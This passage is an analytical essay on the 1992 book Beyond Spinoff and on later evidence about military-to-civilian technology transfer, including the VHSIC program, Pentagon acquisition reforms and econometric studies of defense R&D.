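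| Research support | Agencies fund basic work with no settled use | Lasers; artificial intelligence |
| Spin-on | The military adopts civilian technology | Low-power chips of the kind found in watches |
| Demonstration programs | The government pays firms to develop technology that weapons don't yet use | The VHSIC chip program |

Some of these channels mattered more than others. Branscomb thought procurement had very likely stimulated commercial technology more than defense R&D had. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos bought the first copy of each new supercomputer from IBM and Control Data. More weapons research would not have replaced these early purchases. In aerospace, he thought expensive shared tools, such as software for design and testing, mattered more than the airframes.

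Even a losing bid for a military contract could help a company's commercial business. Boeing bid for the C-5 military transport, lost to Lockheed, and then built the 747 airliner. Song says that Boeing drew on technology it had accumulated during the bid, while Branscomb went further and called the 747 a design derived from the bid. Branscomb added that Boeing had since tried several times, without success, to derive an airliner from a military aircraft.

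### Two cultures

Why was direct conversion so difficult? The five authors put much of the blame on differences in how civilian and military engineers work, which they summarized in a table on page 44 of the book. Matsumura reproduces it in Japanese. In English it reads roughly as follows:

| | Civilian | Military |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What drives design | The market; firms introduce new products as opportunities arise | Military "requirements" |
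| Type of change | Rapid small improvements, with occasional redesigns | Large leaps |
| Product cycle | Years | Decades |
| Development priorities | Process technology, for low cost, high quality and flexibility | Product technology, for performance and long life |
| Production | High productivity and, for consumer goods, large volumes | Low productivity and small volumes |
| R&D and production | Managed together, along with customer service | Sometimes under separate contracts |
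| Sharing of technology | Firms usually keep their advantages to themselves | Subcontractors share know-how |

The difference in priorities is a serious problem for the spin-off thesis. An engineer who has spent years getting the best possible performance from a few hundred parts has had little practice at making a million of them cheaply. Branscomb saw the same bias in universities, where engineering research depended heavily on the Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Energy. Professors on these projects paid little attention to cost or manufacturing, so even students who never worked on weapons learned a defense style of engineering. This somewhat weakens the idea that trained people were the best by-product of defense spending.

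Military suppliers do seem to share more know-how. The American Prospect describes a study by Maryellen Kelley and Todd Watkins, who found that firms with both defense and commercial customers collaborated more with subcontractors, and even with competing plants, than purely civilian American firms did. Kelley and Watkins attributed this to Pentagon policies that required contractors to share expertise.

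Some companies managed to work in both cultures. Hughes Aircraft, one of the book's cases, used the same manufacturing processes and bookkeeping system for its civilian and military satellites. It designed generic components to the standards of its most demanding customer. Lord Corporation, which makes products that reduce vibration, did only 10 to 20 percent of its business in defense. It used the same engineers and factories for military and civilian customers, and could try out new ideas on military projects while the government carried the risk.

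Lord was a second-tier firm, meaning it sold specialized components to prime contractors and avoided most of the paperwork of dealing with the Pentagon directly. The five authors considered such firms a powerful link between the sectors. Branscomb had earlier cited an estimate that they received a quarter of the value of prime contracts, or about $35 billion a year. Good statistics did not exist, because prime contractors kept information about their suppliers confidential.

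Firms that dealt directly with the Pentagon had reasons to keep military and commercial work apart. Bailey visited Oshkosh Truck, which built military and commercial trucks on one production line, and found that the company was seriously considering splitting the line to protect its commercial business from government rules.

### Age, access and opportunity

In his 1989 lecture, Branscomb proposed that the direction in which technology flows between military and civilian uses depends on the technology's age. A young technology offers some new function at high cost and in small numbers, and the government is often its first customer. Military research can advance it, and civilian uses follow. Once the technology matures, companies make it in large volumes, compete on cost and improve it in small steps. Civilian markets then drive its development, and the military adopts the results.

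The model fits microelectronics, the industry Branscomb had in mind, well, but it doesn't fit all the others he discussed. Jet engines and communications satellites were not new in 1989, yet engineers still developed them for both military and civilian customers. Little software moved in either direction, mainly because the military preferred its own programming languages. A technology's age seems to matter largely because the needs of the two groups often grow apart over time, and sharing can continue for decades where those needs stay close.

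Branscomb also listed three conditions for technology to move between the sectors. A firm needs the legal right to use the information, enough experience with the technology to absorb it, and an opportunity to apply it in the other sector. He observed that two of the three are often present without the third, and then very little technology moves. Raytheon, for example, had the magnetron and the engineers who understood it, but lacked a way into the consumer market until it merged with Amana. An engineer in a separate defense division may never get such an opportunity, even if the company also has a commercial division.

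How much defense research spreads to civilian industry makes a great difference to how one measures a country's research effort. In the late 1980s the United States spent three times as much on R&D as Japan. Branscomb said total R&D spending would be the right figure to compare if knowledge spread perfectly through an economy. If nothing spread from defense to civilian industry, only non-defense R&D would count, and as a share of national output, America's was just two-thirds of Japan's.

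These two figures treat defense differently, and one compares totals while the other compares shares of output. Branscomb estimated that about 40 percent of American R&D was related to defense. Without that portion, the United States still spent about 1.8 times Japan's total, which included very little defense research. The United States falls behind only when its nondefense R&D is measured as a share of output. That measure is reasonable if a larger economy has more products to improve and so needs more engineers, but it is less reasonable for a discovery that any number of factories can use.

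Branscomb considered both extremes unrealistic. He also pointed out that research and development differ greatly in how readily they spread. General findings usually spread more easily than the detailed design of a particular missile. Matsumura reports that in 1992, 91 percent of the government's military R&D money went to development and only 2 percent to basic research. The true position was therefore probably closer to the pessimistic case than the size of the American total suggested.

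### The VHSIC program

In 1980 the Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program to bring advanced commercial chip technology into weapons. More than 25 groups of companies and universities signed up at first, including commercial chipmakers such as Motorola, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor.

Defense contractors hoped the program would lead to production contracts. The chipmakers were preparing to compete with Japan in very dense chips, and hoped it would help them make finer circuits and reduce the rising cost of testing. Matsumura writes that after three years, fitting the chips into military systems proved harder than expected, and the Pentagon shifted its attention from manufacturing technology to the performance of specific weapons. An executive at one commercial chipmaker said he couldn't imagine any civilian use for circuits as complicated as the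 ones the military wanted.

Export controls made matters worse by barring participants from exporting the products or even publishing their results. Companies that stayed in the program therefore kept it separate from their commercial divisions, which defeated its purpose. Many others left or cut back.

Song gives a somewhat different account, in which cautious managers specified chips well behind commercial standards. The long lead times of weapons design also left little room for new chips, even ones that worked. The two accounts are compatible, since chips can be both too specialized and out of date. Both writers judged the program a failure.

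Accounts of its cost differ. Matsumura gives a planned budget of $300 million, Branscomb puts the cost at nearly $1 billion, and Song says the final cost was about five times the plan. If Branscomb and Song are both right, the original plan was closer to $200 million. Branscomb also described the aim more modestly, as persuading the three services to adopt denser chips than they were used to.

VHSIC is evidence against the idea that the government can simply replace spin-off with spin-on. The commercial technology existed and the Pentagon was willing to pay for it, but the program's managers ran the program like any other defense project. Song drew the broader lesson that if the government funds dual-use research but leaves the barriers between the sectors in place, it has changed only the subject of the research and is still relying on the spin-off model.

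### What the authors proposed

Beyond Spinoff argued for lowering those barriers, which it listed as complicated contracting rules, security restrictions on technical data and the Pentagon's habit of paying contractors their costs plus a profit. It also argued that defense would have to draw on "the larger, more dynamic, and increasingly global commercial technology base". Dual-use work was one part of a broader policy it called technology diffusion, which meant getting existing knowledge to companies that could use it.

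Branscomb's 1991 paper shows why diffusion appealed to him. Only 30 to 35 percent of the scientists and engineers in American industry worked in R&D. The rest improved production processes, built manufacturing systems and supported products already in use. Small and medium-sized manufacturers couldn't afford research laboratories and learned mostly on the factory floor or from customers and suppliers. Federal research rarely reached them. He wanted the government to help such firms use technology well, and to fund general research that would benefit many companies without favoring any one product.

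*Beyond Spinoff* still gave the Pentagon a large role in dual-use research. Ann Markusen and Joel Yudken, whose *Dismantling the Cold War Economy* appeared the same year, wanted to hand technology policy to civilian agencies. They believed that a "wall of separation" had isolated aerospace, communications and electronics companies from civilian markets while the government let steel, cars and machinery decline. A National Academies panel, whose work Bailey summarizes, proposed an independent Civilian Technology Corporation instead, because it expected government agencies to put their own missions ahead of commercial goals. VHSIC gives that concern some support.

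### Was spin-off ever effective?

The boldest version of the book's thesis appears in what seems to be the publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books (1992). According to this description, spinoff "has never been an effective approach to enriching commercial technology" and was at best a weak and expensive substitute for supporting that technology directly.

The book contains concessions that are hard to reconcile with "never". According to The American Prospect, the authors accepted that semiconductors, computers, jet aircraft and communications satellites would have found commercial uses much more slowly without the Defense Department. They wrote that defense spending had "thoroughly dominated" these industries "during their formative years". The National Academies' *Technology Transfer Systems in the United States and Germany* cites the book for a similar point,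 and adds that defense had since become far less important to most of these industries, with aerospace the exception.

Defining spin-off narrowly, as the accidental commercial use of a military invention, would reconcile the two positions. The Pentagon's early support for chips would not count as spin-off, because officials knowingly "financed rapid movement down the learning curve until commercial markets took over". This distinction is useful for policy, but it makes the bold claim much less interesting, because defenders of military spending had always counted early purchases among its benefits. On that broader definition, the integrated circuit was an obvious success.

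In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) cited *Beyond Spinoff* when he wrote that popular spin-off stories were often exaggerated or even invented, but he still concluded that military procurement had been a major source of commercial technology. Given its concessions, *Beyond Spinoff* makes a strong case that spin-off was not reliable or nearly free, but only a weak case that it never worked.

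The word "substitute" implies that the government could have supported civilian technology directly. Such support might well have produced more for the money. But The American Prospect's reviewers doubted that Americans would have tolerated an openly civilian industrial policy during the Cold War, and thought a Pentagon-led policy was probably the best the country could have managed.

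## How the argument has fared since 1992

Congress passed a defense conversion law within months of the publication of *Beyond Spinoff*. The law set aside $100 million for dual-use technology, $50 million for partnerships to integrate commercial and military work, and $100 million for regional technology alliances. It also required Pentagon officials to consider commercial products first when making purchases. Officials had long considered these products last and preferred equipment that met military specifications, the detailed official rules on how products for the armed forces must perform or be made.

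Congress had been trying to improve spin-off since 1980. Until then, the government owned the inventions it funded and would license them to anyone. Some went unused because no company would spend money turning them into products that its rivals could copy. New laws gave universities some control over such patents and directed federal laboratories to pass their technology on to industry. Bailey writes that little happened at first, because many defense managers disliked helping one company against its competitors and some did not know the policy had changed. These laws rested on the assumption that the government already had technology worth passing on, while the 1992 law also treated commercial industry as a source of technology for the military.

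### The Carnegie Commission and the Pentagon's new buying rules

Two of the book's authors, Ashton Carter and Lewis Branscomb, had already worked on a report that made a similar case. Carter and William Perry prepared *New Thinking and American Defense Technology* (1990) for a task force of the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government that included Branscomb. They wrote that spin-offs had become "fewer and less important" than in earlier decades, and that the Pentagon should use commercial technology wherever military and civilian needs were alike. They thought that unique military specifications, along with much the same barriers that the book would list, blocked the flow of technology between the two sectors in both directions.

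In December 1992 the commission went further and approved a statement that called for completely replacing the Pentagon's buying system with one patterned on commercial practice. It estimated the overhead of the existing system at about $50 billion a year. By the time the statement was published in May 1993, President Clinton had chosen Perry as Deputy Secretary of Defense. Perry became Secretary the next year. He said that most of the technologies the Pentagon depended on, including semiconductors and software, had commercial equivalents, so it did not need a separate defense capability in those fields.

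The administration's Technology Reinvestment Project put public money into dual-use technologies. White and colleagues, who advised the Pentagon's advanced research agency on the project, wrote that it was supposed to make weapons more affordable by integrating the two industrial bases and to make American companies more competitive. These aims can conflict, because a project may produce a successful commercial product that the military doesn't need, or a useful military component with no civilian market, as happened with some of the chips in the VHSIC program. White and colleagues headed their account of the project's origins with Clinton's campaign slogan, "It's the Economy, Stupid", which suggests how much the commercial aim mattered politically.

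Paul Kaminski, an undersecretary of defense, described the wider strategy at a conference reported in the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and National Security* (1997). The Pentagon would draw on commercial research in fields where industry led, such as microelectronics and telecommunications, and have more military parts made on commercial production lines. It would also pay some of the initial cost of adapting commercial components. For example, someone has to test whether a commercial chip can survive extreme heat and humidity, and the manager of a weapons program has little reason to pay for that.

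Kaminski also required program managers to get a waiver to use a military specification, where previously they had to justify departing from one. He expected this to put whole weapons on commercial production lines only in rare cases. Officials already had considerable freedom to buy commercially when a purchase was small, generally under $100,000. Such purchases made up well over 90 percent of all purchases but only a small percentage of spending.

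The best early evaluation came from John Alic's employer, the Office of Technology Assessment. Its report *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994) agreed that the Pentagon could make much more use of commercial industry, but expected smaller and slower savings than many earlier studies had suggested. It found savings hard to document beyond individual cases, though saving even a few percent of defense industrial spending would be worth billions of dollars. The report suggested that the more important benefits might be access to fast-moving commercial technology and the survival of enough defense suppliers as budgets fell.

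The analysts also described the pace of change as glacial, despite broad support in government and industry. Congress had just passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which simplified more contracts and made it harder for the government to demand a company's technical data. They welcomed the act but expected limited savings, because it applied to only part of defense spending and might do little to bring military and commercial work into the same factories, where the savings could be greatest. The evaluation came too early to judge Kaminski's changes, but it counts against the idea that the barriers would fall once officials accepted the argument of *Beyond Spinoff*.

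The book's influence on these changes is easier to document among analysts than among decision-makers. Bailey used its definition of dual-use technology and, like the book, rejected the idea that spin-off needs little government effort. In a survey for the agency that ran the Technology Reinvestment Project, White and colleagues listed it among the "excellent sources" on spin-off and spin-on. But the 1992 law has its own definition of dual-use technology, which also covers services, standards and buying practices. And the Carnegie report shows that Carter and Perry were arguing for the main policy two years before the book came out. The book probably supplied evidence and vocabulary for a change that influential people already wanted.

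### Testing spin-off with data

*Beyond Spinoff* relied mainly on case histories, as did its opponents. Economists have since used large sets of contracts, patents and budgets to look for the effects of military spending. Their results bear on three claims: that military spending produces civilian benefits, that these benefits cost little extra, and that they are at least as large as the benefits of spending the money on civilian research.

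Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that organized much of America's military research in the Second World War. Using data on all the inventions it funded, they found that its spending helped create clusters of technology companies across the country, along with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because companies and skilled people tend to gather where others already are.

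This is good evidence that the benefits can be large and lasting. It weakens the 1992 argument less than it might seem to, because Branscomb had already said that most of the successes came soon after that war. It also doesn't show what the same scientists could have done for civilian industry with the same money.

Seymour Melman feared that military research would take engineers and money away from civilian work. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested a version of this claim with data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. A simple correlation between public and private research would be misleading, because governments may favor industries that are already growing. The economists therefore used predicted changes in defense research, which depend more on a country's military plans than on an industry's commercial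 prospects. They found that defense research led to more privately funded research and faster productivity growth. This makes Melman's argument look weaker, at least for the industries that receive the money, but it doesn't settle whether a civilian program of the same size would have done more.

Draca (2013), in *Reagan's Innovation Dividend*, studied procurement by matching the Defense Department's prime contracts from 1966 to 2003, about 250,000 a year, with the accounts and patents of publicly listed companies. His main sample contained only companies that sold to the department in every year for which he had data. These companies received 84 percent of the department's spending with listed firms.

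When a company's defense contracts grew by 10 percent, its patents and its own research spending each grew by about 0.7 percent. Defense accounted for only about 5 percent of these companies' sales, so even these small increases meant that a dollar of defense sales led to about twice as many patents as a dollar of civilian sales.

The Pentagon may choose companies that are already inventive, which would produce the same pattern even if its money had no effect. To address this, Draca looked at what each company had sold to the Pentagon ten years earlier and used the Pentagon's current spending on those products to predict the company's contracts. A company that had long sold aircraft parts, for example, would benefit from a rise in aircraft spending however inventive it was. This method produced somewhat higher estimates of the money's effect. Draca also calculated that from 1981 to 1984,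 the first years of President Reagan's military build-up, defense procurement accounted for 11.4 percent of the growth in patents per dollar of sales and 6.5 percent of the growth in research per dollar of sales, although defense made up only about 4 percent of all sales.

So military orders seem to stimulate invention, and some of the additional patents were in nonmilitary fields. But a patent does not show that anybody used the invention in a civilian product. The comparison with civilian sales may also be biased toward defense, because the Pentagon buys a lot of advanced equipment and Draca did not adjust for what civilian customers were buying.

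Draca's figures give little support to the claim that spin-off is nearly free. A dollar of defense sales led companies to spend about as much of their own money on research as a dollar of civilian sales did. Defense sales led to more research only when the research that the Pentagon paid for is included, and the extra patents are roughly what one would expect from that extra research. Draca warned against reading his results as an endorsement of defense procurement as innovation policy. Such an endorsement would require a dollar-for-dollar comparison with alternatives such as tax credits for research.

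Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, came closer to the comparison that the strongest version of the thesis requires. They searched the major postwar changes in research funding at five federal agencies for those that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy. They tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after each of these changes, using data from 1948 to 2021.

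Productivity rose slowly after unexpected increases in nondefense research funding, and the rise became clear after 8 to 15 years. An increase that added 1 percent to the government's accumulated stock of research eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the rate of return on nondefense research at between 140 and 210 percent. They found little evidence of a lasting gain from defense research.

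These results are the best statistical evidence for the view that civilian research gives better value, but they do not show that defense research had no benefit. The defense estimates were very imprecise and varied greatly with the method. Fifteen years may also be too short for the benefits to appear, since ARPANET took longer to bring large commercial benefits. By contrast, Antolin-Diaz and Surico, whom Fieldhouse and Mertens cite, found that increases in military spending raise productivity in the long run because more of the government's money then goes to research.

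Most of the additional nondefense money in the study went to NASA, and the next largest share went to the National Institutes of Health. The high return is therefore mainly a return on medical research and on the space program, which Cold War critics of spin-off had often grouped with military research. The study doesn't test the policy of technology diffusion that *Beyond Spinoff* recommended.

The kind of research may matter more than the agency that pays for it. The nondefense increases paid for relatively more basic research and lasting growth in research at universities and government laboratories. The defense increases went mostly to development and product improvement, with companies doing more of the work. Branscomb had expected development work to spread less easily, and secrecy further limits the spread of military results. Like Moretti and colleagues, Fieldhouse and Mertens found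 that companies spent more of their own money on research after a defense increase, but they also found that this effect later reversed.

### Commercial parts and military systems

Civilian productivity is a poor guide to whether a country has the best weapons. Some defense specialists think the American research system still leads in what matters for war and warnings of decline are exaggerated. In the late 2010s the United States spent more than $75 billion a year on military R&D, more than the entire defense budget of Russia, Britain, France, Germany or Japan. Annual spending had not fallen below $55 billion, in 2018 dollars, since 1983.

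Their argument is about skills as well as money. Prime contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman know how to combine many parts into a weapon that works under attack. Rivalry between the armed services produces competing solutions to the same problem, and nonprofit research centers that work only for the government retain knowledge of earlier projects, including the failures. Commercial technology already reaches weapons through the contractors' suppliers. People who take this view see little need for special offices to attract companies from Silicon Valley.

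The opposing argument is that the best components increasingly come from civilian markets, where anyone can buy them. Kaminski complained that weapons still took far longer to develop than comparable commercial technology. Potential enemies would have access to the same commercial technology, so he expected the advantage to go to whichever country put it into service fastest.

The roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan are an extreme example. Harrison, Rao and Mulloth's *Developing an Innovation-Based Ecosystem at the U.S. Department of Defense* (May 2017) described how insurgents built them for tens or hundreds of dollars, with triggers adapted from consumer electronics. New designs appeared within weeks or months, often almost as soon as American forces had a countermeasure to the last one. By the estimates it cites, the Pentagon had spent $60 billion to $100 billion on the problem since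 2003. The insurgents were clearly putting civilian technology to military use faster than the Pentagon could respond, though this is little evidence of who can build the best complex weapons, such as submarines.

Both sides may be largely right. Defenders of the American system claim an advantage in integrating components into weapons, and Japan in the 1980s had little experience of that despite its excellent components. They also accept that civilian companies supply much of the underlying technology, which was a central point of *Beyond Spinoff*. The two sides still disagree about whether the prime contractors adopt that technology quickly enough. This can't be settled by pointing to a large research budget, which measures spending, not how soon the results reach a country's forces.

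### "Spin-on" in 2017

Harrison and colleagues credited the idea of spin-on to Jay Stowsky and used the word much as he and Steven Vogel had. They used "spin-off" in a less familiar sense, to mean a strategy in which commercial industry takes over the cost of production and the military benefits from the lower prices of a large market. The main beneficiary is therefore the military rather than civilian industry.

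But they had not abandoned the older thesis. They listed semiconductors, nuclear energy and the internet among the technologies that came from military procurement or had strong links to it, and cited Draca and an earlier version of the work by Moretti and colleagues. They wrote that Draca had attributed a sharp increase in corporate research in the 1980s to Pentagon investment, but he had credited defense procurement with only a small part of the growth.

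Harrison and colleagues thought, as *Beyond Spinoff* had argued, that differences in culture and regulation kept military and civilian engineers apart. But the 1992 book drew many of its examples from established companies, such as Hughes Aircraft and Lord Corporation, while Harrison and colleagues put their hopes in start-ups and individual inventors. They recommended an accelerator called MD5, which the Pentagon had set up at the National Defense University in 2016. It taught entrepreneurship to military staff and students, ran weekend competitions to build prototypes, and gave new companies access to defense laboratories.

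Their main worry about spin-on also differed from that of the 1980s, when Americans feared depending on Japan, an ally, for the best memory chips. By 2017 a growing share of the world's research was commercial or done outside the United States, and the Pentagon had no exclusive right to the results.
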